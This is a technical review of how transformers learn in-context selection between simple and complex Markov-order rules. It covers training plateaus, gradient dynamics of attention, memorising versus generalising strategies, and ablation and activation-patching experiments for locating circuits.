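The theory in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) covers training data in which each sequence comes from one of several separate processes, such as a mixture of order-1 and order-3 chains. A good predictor of such data has to work out from the prompt which process is running. But the argument is about how the loss falls along the prompt, and it doesn't require a network to store the posterior as a separate quantity. A transformer can attend to the whole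 prompt so far at every position, and the counts that reveal the order also determine the prediction.

In its simplest form, a complexity belief would be a single coordinate that tracks D, the log odds of order 1 against order 3. Long prompts are a poor place to look for it, because the posterior there is practically zero or one and a probe for it only has to tell the two orders apart. Prompts with mixed evidence are more informative. The earlier example with two symbols and 32 transitions, where the choice is between orders 0 and 1, shows the values that such a coordinate should track:

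| After each symbol: same / other | Log odds of order 0 against order 1 | Predicted chance that the last symbol repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 8 / 8 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 10 / 6 | −0.1 | 0.56 |
| 12 / 4 | −3.0 | 0.71 |
| 4 / 12 | −3.0 | 0.29 |

The last two prompts give equally strong evidence for order 1 but lead to opposite predictions. They would lie at opposite ends of a coordinate that measures how often symbols repeat, but close together on one that represents belief about the order.

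A network trained only on order-3 chains, which never switches to bigram statistics, would be a useful control, as in Jerpelea's experiment. If a probe could read D from this network as well as from the main one, the information would probably be a by-product of counting. If the main network does use the coordinate, shifting that coordinate towards order 1 should move the prediction from tetragram towards bigram statistics wherever the two differ, and should change nothing where they agree.

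The belief might also be held where a probe on the residual stream would miss it. Wei and colleagues constructed a circuit for inferring parent positions in which the posterior exists only as attention weights. In a two-layer network, the last MLP could compute the weights of the two orders internally and add only the final mixture to the stream. The RRXOR result suggests that a belief can be spread over several layers, so that a probe on any single layer would fail.

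## In what order does gradient descent learn the simple and the complex rule?

The second question that Deora and colleagues left open is how gradient descent produces the circuits and beliefs described so far, which are those of trained networks. Most of the relevant evidence comes from networks trained on chains of a single order. Those networks learn the simple rules first, and their loss falls in steps.

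### Plateaus between the rules

Edelman and colleagues compared the output of their two-layer networks with three rules as the networks learned order-1 Markov chains. The networks first gave all symbols equal probability, then predicted from unigram statistics (the overall frequencies of the symbols in the prompt), and finally from bigram statistics. The loss dropped quickly to the level of the unigram rule, stayed near it for a long time, and then dropped quickly again to close to the Bayes-optimal level.

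A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes. Ten runs with different random seeds all showed the same pattern, although the loss dropped at different times. In one-layer networks, the second drop never came. On order-2 chains, a network with three heads per layer went through four stages. It first assigned equal probabilities, then used unigram, bigram and finally trigram statistics.

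### Does the simple rule hold up the next one?

Edelman and colleagues tested whether the unigram stage helps or delays learning of the bigram rule by changing the training chains. If there are two symbols and both are equally likely to repeat, each makes up about half of a long sequence, so symbol frequencies don't help prediction. Networks trained on chains close to this learned the bigram rule much faster and without a long plateau, even when the test chains came from the original distribution.

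This is evidence that the simpler rule causes delay, but the new chains also make the bigram rule more useful. With two symbols whose repeat probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly, a predictor that uses the last symbol needs on average about 0.12 fewer bits per symbol than one that uses only the long-run frequencies. If both symbols share one uniformly drawn repeat probability, the difference is about 0.28 bits. The networks may have learned the bigram rule faster partly because it reduced the loss by more than twice as much.

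A calculation with a smaller model supports the distraction account more directly. The model replaces the first layer with one weight for each distance back from a position, and the second with a matrix that compares symbols. It has no softmax, and all its weights start equal. After one gradient step, the matrix already favours matching equal symbols, as the bigram rule requires, but the distance weight that increases most is the one for the current position, which is unhelpful. Attention to the current position combined with a nearly uniform matrix gives the unigram rule. The weight for "one back" overtakes the others only at the second step. If both symbols are equally likely to repeat, the initial push towards the current position disappears.

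However, when Edelman and colleagues trained this small model, it spent little or no time at the unigram rule, although it can represent that rule. So having a simple rule available is not enough to produce a plateau.

### Why training lingers at a simpler rule

Gradient descent moves slowly where the gradient is close to zero. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, proved that the simpler n-gram rules correspond to parameter settings where this happens. Their network is a simplified form of the two-layer matching circuit, with one first-layer head for each position it looks back to. They turn a tetragram rule into a bigram rule by switching off the heads that look two and three positions back and setting the corresponding second-layer entries to zero.

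To bring one of these heads back into use, training has to change two things. The head must output its symbol, and the second layer must compare it. Either change alone leaves every prediction as it was, so neither has a gradient. (The product xy is similar at x = y = 0, where changing only one factor has no effect.)

The weights that are still in use have almost no gradient either, for a different reason. Suppose b is always preceded by c or a, equally often, and the next token is a with probability 0.9 after cb and 0.1 after ab. The bigram rule predicts a with probability 0.5 after b, which is 0.4 too low after cb and 0.4 too high after ab. A small change to the weights in use shifts both predictions equally, so the gradients from the two errors cancel when averaged over prompts.

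Varre and colleagues bound the size of the gradient at the k-gram rule, up to constant factors, by

$$\sqrt c\;\mathbb E\,\big\|p(\cdot\mid \text{last } k-1 \text{ symbols})-\hat p_k\big\|^2+T\sqrt c\,e^{-c},$$

where c is the scale of the weights, T is the prompt's length and p̂_k is the rule's prediction. The first term measures how far the estimated frequencies are from the true probabilities, and the second how far attention is from exact matching. Both vanish as T and c grow together. Varre and colleagues give the first term an exponential rate of decay in T, but the mean squared error of an estimated frequency falls only like 1/T. If c grows in proportion to T, the gradient still goes to zero, only at the slower rate of 1/√T.

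The theorem describes only the loss around these rules. It doesn't predict how long a network stays at a rule or how it leaves, and it doesn't explain the order in which the network learns the rules. Varre and colleagues extend the argument, under further assumptions, to rules that match only an older symbol, such as the one two places back. In their random order-2 chains, that symbol matters as much as the last one, but the network they trained learned to use the last one first.

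That network had two first-layer heads and was trained on sequences of 32 symbols from order-2 chains with five symbols. At the bigram plateau, both heads attended one place back. The second head then moved to two places back, and the network began to use trigram statistics. Each of the 25 possible two-symbol contexts occurs only about once in 32 symbols, so the plateaus occur even when sequences are far from the infinite length that the theorem assumes. In another experiment, with order-3 chains, the loss plateaus matched the losses of the unigram, bigram, trigram and tetragram rules.

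### When one order is rare

A network trained on a mixture of order-1 and order-3 sequences has to learn the tetragram rule without giving up the bigram rule. Deora and colleagues found that their networks learned the bigram rule even when order-1 sequences were rare. But the rarer order-3 sequences were, the more steps a network needed to learn the tetragram rule. When they were much rarer than order-1 sequences, the network tended to make bigram-like predictions on order-3 prompts too.

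The larger batches that eased this problem had 64 sequences instead of 32. If 90% of the sequences are order-1, a batch of 64 has about six order-3 sequences instead of three. Deora and colleagues attribute the improvement to the additional order-3 sequences, but a larger batch also makes each gradient less noisy, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The imbalance between the rules does not seem to come from how much learning both lowers the loss. By a rough calculation for 300 symbols, always using the tetragram rule instead of the bigram rule raises the loss by about 0.1 bits per symbol on an order-1 sequence and lowers it by about 0.2 bits on an order-3 sequence. If 90% of the sequences are order-1, a network that can switch between the rules has an average loss about 0.02 bits lower than one that only uses the bigram rule. If 10% are order-1, its loss is about 0.01 bits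 lower than that of a network that only uses the tetragram rule. Networks more reliably learned to switch in the second case, even though it lowers the loss less.

The order of learning is a better explanation. Networks trained on higher-order chains pass through a bigram stage even without any order-1 sequences, so a network trained on the mixture probably learns the bigram rule early, whatever the share of order-1 sequences. If 10% of the sequences are order-1, replacing the bigram rule with the tetragram rule on every prompt lowers the average loss by about 0.17 bits, and the network can later learn to use the bigram rule on order-1 prompts. If 90% are order-1, the same change raises the loss by about 0.07 bits. The tetragram rule then lowers the loss only if the network can already restrict it to order-3 prompts, so the network has to learn the rule and when to apply it at the same time.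 Deora and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Wider networks learned both rules in fewer steps, although the trend was weaker in networks with 8 or 12 layers than in those with 6. In two-layer networks with a single second-layer head, adding heads to the first layer also sped up learning, but the width grew with the number of heads, so either could explain the speedup.

Deora and colleagues tested a curriculum (training on easier tasks first) only for linear regression. For problems with 20 weights, training began with five active weights and added two every 2,000 steps. Once it reached ten, half of each batch stayed at ten while the other half continued up to 20. Without the curriculum, the network took much longer to settle on the ten-weight model for prompts with 15 examples from that class.

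The simpler hypothesis isn't always quick to learn. The bigram rule requires copying fewer symbols than the tetragram rule and can help a network on both kinds of sequence. The ten-weight solution, however, helps only once the network can detect that the other ten weights are zero.

### How training changes one attention score

Gradient descent changes what a head attends to by changing its attention scores. At a given position, a head has a score s_j, an attention weight α_j and a value vector v_j for each position j it can read, and it outputs g = Σ α_j v_j. If u is the gradient of the loss L with respect to g, then b_j = u·v_j is the rate at which the loss would rise if the head added more of v_j to its output, so position j is helpful when b_j is negative.

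Raising the score s_k increases the weight α_k and takes weight from every other position in proportion to what it has. In symbols, the derivative of α_j with respect to s_k is α_k(1 − α_k) if j = k and −α_jα_k otherwise. Multiplying each derivative by b_j and adding up gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k}=\alpha_k\Big(b_k-\sum_j\alpha_j b_j\Big).$$

The gradient with respect to a position's attention score is the position's attention weight times the difference between its contribution and the weighted average contribution. Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, so the score rises if the position helps reduce the loss more than average.

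In a two-position example, the first position holds a and the second holds b. Each value vector adds 1 to the output score of its own symbol, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The next symbol is a.

| Attention on position 1 | Predicted probability of a | b₁ | b₂ | Average | Gradient for s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | −0.014 |

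In the first row, a step with learning rate 1 raises s₁ by 0.25 and lowers s₂ by the same amount. This increases attention on position 1 from 0.50 to 0.62 and the probability of a from 0.50 to 0.56. In the second row, the prediction is worse, but the gradient is about 17 times smaller because the head gives almost no attention to the position that would help. Varre and colleagues use the same property in their proof. When the model implements the bigram rule, positions that follow a different symbol get no attention and so contribute nothing to the gradient.

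Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive this formula and combine it with the update for the values. With learning rate η, a value vector v_j changes by

$$\Delta v_j=-\eta\sum_i\alpha_{ij}u_i,$$

where i runs over the positions that read it. Each reader pulls the value in the direction that would reduce its own loss, and readers that attend to it more pull harder. The two updates reinforce each other. A head attends more to a helpful value, and that value then becomes more helpful to the head.

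Agarwal and colleagues compare this loop to expectation-maximization (EM), a standard algorithm for fitting mixtures of components. EM alternates between estimating the probability that each component produced each data point and refitting each component to the data weighted by those probabilities. In their comparison, attention weights correspond to the probabilities and value vectors to the components. They present the comparison as an interpretation and don't prove that each step improves an EM objective.

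Their main experiment gives the comparison little support. They trained a single attention head on one Markov chain with eight symbols, once with ordinary gradient descent and once with a learning rate ten times higher for the values. The second version reached the first one's final loss in about 430 steps instead of 1,000. But ordinary training had learned very little by then. Its final loss was 2.058, compared with 2.079 for giving all eight symbols equal probability and about 1.83 for a predictor that knows the chain. The faster version reached 1.970. The higher learning rate alone would explain the faster progress, without EM. Since there was only one chain, the network could also store it in its weights without learning anything in context.

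Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, works out where gradient descent can be interpreted exactly as EM. If the objective is log Σ exp(−d_j), where d_j is the distance of an input from component j, then its derivative with respect to d_j is minus the posterior probability of component j. Every gradient step therefore weights its updates as EM would. In a network that predicts symbols, this holds at the output, where the gradient for a symbol's score is its predicted probability, minus one if that symbol occurred.

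The identity fails inside an attention layer. Oursland obtains the same score formula as above and points out that positions compete on how much they reduce the loss, not on how probable they are as sources of the data. The paper also limits its claims to training and explicitly does not address how a transformer with frozen weights tracks a posterior as it reads a prompt. Complexity selection happens in that situation, so the implicit-EM account can't explain it by itself. The account's posterior is over components and guides weight updates, which is different from a posterior over Markov orders that the network computes from a prompt.

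### What the convergence proofs cover

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, prove where training ends for a two-layer network, which the formula for one score doesn't determine. In their task, each position depends on at most one earlier position, its parent. The parents are the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities change from one sequence to the next. They prove that after training on sequences of length T, each position that has a parent puts all but about 1/T of its first-layer attention on it, and that the loss approaches its minimum as T grows. In an order-1 chain, every parent is the previous position, and the trained network is an induction head.

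The central step concerns the first-layer gradient, whose entry for a pair of positions depends on how informative the symbols there are about each other. The parent always has the largest entry. For two symbols that each repeat with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the entry for the position k steps back is ρ^(k+1), up to a common factor. With a repeat probability of 0.9, ρ is 0.8, and the entries for one, two and three steps back are 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. Attention to the previous position therefore grows fastest.

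The same calculation explains why the networks in Edelman and colleagues' experiments, while learning the bigram rule, also began to give more weight to positions three or five steps back, which don't help prediction. If ρ varies evenly between −1 and 1 across training chains, the average entries for one, two and three steps back are 1/3, 0 and 1/5. Every chain pushes the weights for odd distances in the same direction, while at even distances the chains that tend to repeat cancel out those that tend to alternate.

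The common factor includes how strongly the second layer already matches equal symbols. If that strength were zero, the first layer would have no gradient. Nichani and colleagues avoid this by starting the second layer with a small preference for equal symbols. In the small model of Edelman and colleagues, the first training step produced that preference.

The case of several parents is harder, because different heads have to attend to different parents. Nichani and colleagues observed this in trained networks but did not prove that training leads to it. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) prove that training converges for chains in which each symbol depends on a fixed set of earlier ones. In the first of three phases, the MLP picks out the set of positions that matter. Each first-layer head then concentrates on one of those positions, and finally the second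 layer's matching becomes sharper. The result is an induction head that matches several symbols at once.

All of these proofs simplify the network or its training:

| Analysis | What it proves | Main simplifications |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | Two gradient steps reach the bigram rule | Two symbols, no softmax, specially chosen chains for the second step |
| Nichani and colleagues | Training finds single parents | Layers trained one after the other, exact average loss instead of batches |
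| Chen and colleagues | Training finds a set of parents | Infinitely small steps, MLP replaced by products of matches, first-layer attention based only on position |

Varre and colleagues add that Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages and make its heads attend to different positions from the start. This removes the plateaus, so Chen and colleagues' proof shows that a network can reach the complex rule but not how it gets past the simpler ones. Wei and colleagues study networks that infer the parents from the prompt, but their proof covers only the first gradient step.

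### The missing case: both rules and a switch

Deora and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no existing theory covered classes of tasks nested in this way, and none of the analyses above fully does. The theorem of Varre and colleagues comes closest because it is stated for a general distribution over chains. Order-1 chains are a special kind of order-3 chain, so the theorem covers a mixture of the two, and the bigram rule should be nearly stationary for that mixture too. But the theorem applies in the limit of very long sequences, where the tetragram rule also predicts order-1 sequences perfectly. Switching to bigram statistics therefore helps a network only at finite length.

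In the other convergence proofs, the relevant positions are the same in every prompt. The simplified MLP of Chen and colleagues has one trainable weight for each set of positions that could matter. Training could favor the last symbol alone (bigram statistics), the last three symbols (tetragram statistics), or a blend. The result would apply to every prompt, so this part of the network couldn't switch between a simple and a complex rule. In the task of Wei and colleagues, the parents do change between prompts, but every candidate hypothesis is equally complex.

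A theory of selection would have to explain how the choice of rule comes to depend on the prompt. In a soft-matching head, order-3 sequences push the scale β for the older symbols up and order-1 sequences push it down, so training should bring β to an intermediate value where the two effects cancel on average. Agarwal and colleagues expect no circuit to form when the useful position keeps changing between training sequences, because the gradients average out.

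There may be a way out of the compromise. Suppose an earlier layer supplies some feature z that tends to be higher on order-3 prompts, and the scale becomes β + γz, with γ starting at zero. The gradient for γ is then the average of z times the gradient for β. Since the gradient for β averages to zero at the compromise, this is the covariance of the two:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma}=\mathbb E\Big[z\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta}\Big]=\mathrm{Cov}\Big(z,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta}\Big).$$

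It is generally not zero if z carries any information about the order, so even a crude clue, such as how evenly the symbols occur, could start the switch, and later training could replace that clue with a better one. If the network has no such feature yet, it has to learn the feature and its use at the same time, which is the same difficulty as at the bigram plateau. The learning curves of Deora and colleagues don't show which case occurs, because they measure how close the output is to each rule and not what the network uses to choose between them.

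## What decides which strategy training ends with?

A network trained on a fixed set of tasks can memorise them or estimate each one from scratch using the prompt, and only the second strategy works on tasks outside the set. Memorising the tasks gives lower training loss if the network has enough capacity, yet some networks estimate from scratch for part or all of training. Theories that try to explain this are relevant to how transformers choose between simple and complex hypotheses, because switching between rules is itself a strategy that competes with simpler ones that always use the same rule.

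### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as if it were Bayesian inference over two strategies. Let M be the ideal predictor that remembers the training tasks and G the one that assumes any task could occur. After N training steps on D tasks, they model the network's prediction on a prompt s as

$$h(s)=\sigma(\eta)\,M(s)+(1-\sigma(\eta))\,G(s),\qquad \sigma(\eta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},$$

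where η is the log odds of memorising against generalising:

$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G-L_M)-\log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks, and K is its complexity in bits. The first term is the evidence from training. An ideal learner would accumulate this evidence in proportion to N, but a network's rate of progress falls as N^(−α), so its total grows as N^(1−α). The second term is a prior that penalises every extra bit of complexity, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

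They estimated K by compressing each predictor's Python code, along with any data it needs, using four standard programs and taking the smallest result. For M, the data include the table of all training tasks, so K_M grows with D while K_G stays the same.

With the invented values α = 1/2, a complexity penalty of 10 and γ(L_G − L_M) = 0.1, the formula gives η = 0.1√N − 10. The weight on memorising is then under 1% after 2,500 steps, one half after 10,000 and over 99% after 22,500. A larger collection of tasks makes M more complex and brings its predictions closer to those of G. If the penalty doubles and the loss difference halves, the crossover moves from 10,000 steps to 160,000. This is why the formula predicts that the delay before memorisation grows faster than the number of tasks.

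Wurgaft and colleagues found such a superlinear delay in networks that learned to predict draws from urns. They trained for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, but for 2 million with 256 and 10 million with 512. In the last two crossovers they observed, the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula predicts.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ, once for each grid of task numbers and training times. Across 72 grids, the formula reproduced the networks' outputs with an average R² of 0.97 in regression, an agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. Those are very good fits for three parameters. The complexity measure is the weakest part of the formula. In three classification conditions, they had to multiply the code size of the generalising predictor by five to get a good match. The fitted β also fell as the MLPs got wider, so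 the penalty depends on the network as well as the predictor.

### Solutions that appear and then fade

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) give a similar account but measure complexity differently. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on regression problems with eight weights and 16 examples per prompt. "Ridge" in the table means ridge regression, the generalising predictor for this task.

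| Training tasks | Error on new tasks during training | Final predictions |
|---|---|---|
| up to 8 | at most a partial dip towards the error of ridge | memorising |
| 16 to 128 | falls towards the error of ridge, then rises | memorising |
| 182 and 256 | falls, then rises part of the way | in between |
| 362 or more | falls and stays low | ridge |

Their explanation uses the log odds of ridge against memorising after n training samples:

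$$(\ell_M-\ell_R)\,n+(\lambda_M-\lambda_R)\log n.$$

Here ℓ is the loss of each solution and λ is its local learning coefficient, an effective parameter count that discounts weights whose exact values hardly matter. The formula has the same form as the large-sample approximation for Markov orders, with the training set in place of the prompt and the network's weights in place of the chain's probabilities. The estimates of λ come from sampling weights near those of a trained network and measuring how much the loss rose on average. The estimate for memorising networks increased with the number of tasks and passed the estimate for ridge at about the point where transient solutions began. Above 32 tasks it unexpectedly stopped rising, perhaps because the networks had memorised the tasks only approximately.

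The formula also predicts that every network will eventually move away from ridge, because n outgrows log n, but the networks with 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the cause is limited capacity, too little training or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

Wurgaft and colleagues suspect that the networks were trained too little. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the outputs kept getting closer to both the memorising predictor and ridge, but they approached the memorising predictor faster. They take this as refuting the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to ridge. It is less certain that the trend would continue to full memorisation, especially since some of Wurgaft and colleagues' runs levelled off before reaching it.

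### Which strategy forms first

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, mapped the strategies that two-layer transformers use when trained on between 4 and 2,048 fixed order-1 chains with ten symbols. The candidates are the four described earlier: retrieving stored chains or inferring a new one, from single-symbol frequencies or from bigrams. Two tests on the trained networks separate them:

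- Shuffling the prompt keeps the symbol frequencies and destroys the transitions. If the predictions change a lot, the network was using bigrams.
- Given a prompt from a new chain, a network that retrieves will predict transitions closer to its training chains than to an equally large set of fresh random chains. A network that infers will show no such pull.

They also fitted a weighted average of the four ideal strategies to the model's outputs at each stage, and it matched them almost perfectly. With 64 training chains, inference with single symbols had the largest weight at first, then inference with bigrams did. After about 1,000 steps, the weight gradually shifted to retrieval with bigrams, and predictions on new chains got worse.

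Changes to the set-up moved these boundaries. Networks four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before bigram inference appeared. With two symbols, bigram inference did not take over even at 2,048 chains. Retrieval from single-symbol frequencies disappeared when each token encoded a whole transition, because a network could then count transitions without first pairing up symbols.

Park and colleagues conclude that wider networks learn retrieval faster. Wurgaft and colleagues would say that width lowers the penalty on complexity, and the outputs are consistent with both explanations. Gibson and colleagues separated speed from complexity by intervening in training. In their networks, inference with bigrams appeared only above about 94 chains. This threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the growth of previous-token attention by shrinking its gradient, which doesn't change what the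 network computes from given weights. Speeding up memorising by supplying the chain's identity to the second MLP raised the threshold tenfold. The identity signal also makes memorising simpler, so complexity could also explain that result. Complexity can't easily explain the doubling, because the loss and complexity of both strategies stayed the same.

Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold as a race between two circuits. Suppose the model gives the correct next symbol a probability of ϑπ_a + (1 − ϑ)π_b, where π_a and π_b are the probabilities from circuits a and b. Gradient descent raises ϑ when π_a is larger than π_b. The gradient that reaches circuit a is multiplied by ϑ, so the circuit with more weight also learns faster. Near the threshold, 64 runs on the same chains with different random seeds split into two groups: some formed an induction head early, and the others had none after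 50,000 steps. The outcome therefore depends partly on how fast each circuit learns and on the random seed, which a formula based only on N and D can't account for.

However, the strategy a network learns first may not be the one it ends with. With between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the networks inferred first and memorised later. The delay before memorising grew in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it would be 25 times as long at 6,300 chains as at 3,500. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the networks never to memorise, however long training lasts. Both the limit and the claim that longer training would not overcome it are extrapolations, and a second method put the limit nearer 5,000. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the final MLP cut the limit by a factor of ten, which suggests that capacity causes the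 limit.

### Rivals that share components

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found two strategies that share half the network, whereas the race picture treats strategies as separate circuits. Each prompt contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third image for the network to label. One of the first two images always belongs to the same class as the third. Each of the 12,800 classes keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can either copy the matching image's label or remember which label belongs to which class.

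The two-layer, attention-only networks first learned to copy. Later they used remembered labels, but only to choose between the two labels in the prompt. Swapping those labels shows which strategy determines the output, and by this test the networks shifted gradually from copying to memory between about 3 and 20 million training sequences. The second layer hardly changed during the transition. Its heads copied a label forward under both strategies, while the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network, they behaved much as before.

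The shared layer also helps copying emerge. On data that could be solved only by copying, training stalled on a long plateau, but it went quickly when the second layer was fixed at the final weights from an ordinary run. Second-layer weights from networks that had never been able to use copying also worked, but only if they were taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. After that, the layer was apparently too specialised.

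In a small mathematical model of this race, the faster strategy survives if it eventually performs as well as the other. This suggested changing the data so that the matching image in the prompt was identical to the third image, rather than another drawing of the same character. With this change, copying became more accurate and did not fade.

### Is generalising just unfinished memorising?

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that no second circuit is needed. They analysed kernel regression, which fits a weighted combination of fixed features and so can't form circuits, on the regression task of Raventós and colleagues. Such a learner picks up simple polynomial terms first. An early one is

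$$x_{\text{new}}\cdot\sum_i y_i x_i,$$

which has degree three in the numbers of the prompt. With many examples, the sum is nearly proportional to the true weight vector, whether or not that vector was in training. The terms that pull predictions towards the stored tasks have higher degrees and need more data. In this account, a network generalises because it has learned only the beginning of the memorising solution.

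Those higher terms depend on how far the collection of tasks departs from a normal distribution. Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers with collections of 256 tasks each. They varied the tasks' fourth cumulant, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a normal distribution. With an ordinary random collection, the networks generalised and then memorised. Reducing the cumulant to 30% of its usual size delayed memorisation, and when it was zero, the networks generalised until training ended.

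This is a problem for measuring complexity by the size of the stored table, since tables of 256 tasks take up similar space whatever their cumulant. It doesn't show that transformers work like kernels. With this experiment's 16 examples and eight weights, the degree-three term recovers on average only 64% of the true weight vector, so a transformer that gets close to ridge regression has learned more than that term. The interventions of Gibson and colleagues also show that identifiable circuits affect the outcome on Markov chains.

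Two other solvable models from 2026 give the same order of events. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies documents drawn from a finite set of topics. It predicts that the in-context solution is available early, while the specialised one emerges only once the training tokens outnumber the parameters of the process that generated them. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), test loss rises during training when there are few training prompts and falls steadily when there are many.

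### From a strategy in the weights to a choice in the prompt

These results concern the strategy that a network's parameters come to implement during training. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, η depends on N and D but not on the prompt s, so a trained network weights M and G the same way on every prompt. Complexity selection requires a weighting that changes with the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues say they do not explain how a network weighs its solutions at inference time.

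Some evidence suggests that networks don't switch between memorising and inferring from prompt to prompt. Park and colleagues fitted their four weights only on sequences from the training chains, and the same weights predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall. Those predictions should have failed if the networks had relied on memorised chains for familiar prompts and on inference for unfamiliar ones. Training doesn't reward such a switch, because it never includes unfamiliar chains.

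But the memorising strategy does contain its own selector. In the circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the second layer's attention averages these codes over the prompt. The last MLP then combines the average with the current symbol to make the prediction. When they replaced the average from one chain's prompt with the average from another's, the network predicted according to the other chain. Linear decoders also indicated that the average holds the posterior over the stored chains rather than the transition frequencies. The intervention confirms that ordinary training can produce a circuit that selects a hypothesis from the prompt. But the stored chains are all of order 1, so none is simpler than another.

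We can treat the question of whether training would also produce a selector between orders as a trade-off between three strategies: always use bigram statistics, always use tetragram statistics, or compute both and switch. Switching needs the most circuitry. By the rough figures given earlier for 300 symbols, using tetragram statistics adds 0.1 bits per symbol to the loss on order-1 sequences, and using bigram statistics adds 0.2 on order-3 sequences. The table shows how much perfect switching would reduce the loss.

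| Order-1 share of training | Best single rule | Saving from switching (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | tetragram | 0 |
| 10% | tetragram | 0.01 |
| 50% | tetragram | 0.05 |
| 67% | either | 0.07 |
| 90% | bigram | 0.02 |
| 100% | bigram | 0 |

When the training data has no order-1 sequences, a selector makes the network more complex without reducing the loss. This fits the results of Deora and colleagues, whose networks trained only on order-3 chains never switched rules. A bias towards simple weights therefore works against a preference for simple hypotheses in the prompt, because the simplest network uses one rule for everything. The selector also reduces the loss less on longer sequences, where tetragram estimates are less noisy.

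The savings alone don't predict how easily networks learn to switch, since the networks in Deora and colleagues' experiments had more trouble at 90% than at 10%. The trade-off could still hold if the penalty for going from the bigram rule to a selector is more than twice the penalty for going from the tetragram rule. This is plausible because a tetragram circuit already copies the last symbol, along with two others, and the two rules could share a copying head, as the strategies studied by Singh and colleagues did. Nobody has measured these penalties in a transformer. The size of compressed code would be a poor guide to them, since a program that counts tetragrams needs only one changed number to count bigrams.

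*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar step in the training of reasoning models. A model trained on both forward and backward solutions to arithmetic problems at first picked between them at random. Reinforcement learning then taught it to work forwards when evaluating an expression and backwards when inverting one. The analogy is loose because the right method is clear from the arithmetic problem, whereas the order of a Markov chain has to be inferred from statistical evidence in the prompt.

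If the trade-off governs selectors, simpler ones should develop first. A network that inferred the order from a crude cue might gain most of the 0.05 bits available in an equal mixture, leaving little to gain from computing the exact posterior.

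## Which experiments would identify the selecting circuit?

Deora and colleagues measured only their networks' outputs. To find the circuit that selects the order, a researcher has to alter parts of a network while it processes a prompt and see how the prediction changes. Deora and colleagues' main network is small enough to test every component, since it has only 42: six heads and one MLP in each of six layers.

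### Removing components and swapping them

Ablation, which means removing a component and measuring the effect, is the simplest method, but it can mislead when several heads do the same job. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer networks to label an image by copying the label of a matching image in the prompt. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head reached 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off, and those seven did about as well without it. Someone who removed heads only one at a time could have concluded that none of them mattered.

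Zeroing a head can also put the network in a state that no prompt produces. Activation patching avoids part of this problem. The researcher runs the network on two prompts, replaces a component's output on one (the recipient) with its output on the other (the donor), and lets the later layers run as usual. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats this as an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would take on a different input. The network does produce the inserted value on the donor prompt, but the combination of that value with the recipient's other activations may still be unusual. A badly chosen pair of prompts is a bigger danger, because if the prompts differ in several ways, the patch may carry any of those differences.

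Path patching changes only what one later component receives from an earlier one and holds the other connections at their normal values. Singh and colleagues used a related ablation to check whether first-layer heads affected the answer directly. When they fixed the second layer's attention patterns and values and removed the first layer's outputs, accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. The first layer therefore affected the answer through the second. The six-layer network has 771 possible connections between components, and more if queries, keys and values count separately, so it makes sense to patch whole components first and trace paths only from those that matter.

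### Why an attention pattern is weak evidence

There is good reason to test more than just the heads with the expected attention pattern, although testing only those would be quicker. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed the heads of three language models with about a billion active parameters (Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE) through training. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one at least 50 times as much as to other positions on average. In each model, of all the heads that were among the first to pass this test or that passed it at the end of training, only about a third did both.

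One OLMoE head's induction pattern weakened during training from 156 times the baseline to the baseline level. Zeroing the head at the end of training still lowered accuracy on an artificial copying test by 3.1 percentage points. Zeroing another head, which never had the induction pattern, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Both heads attended to the earlier occurrence of the current token itself, which Xu interprets as another step of the same circuit.

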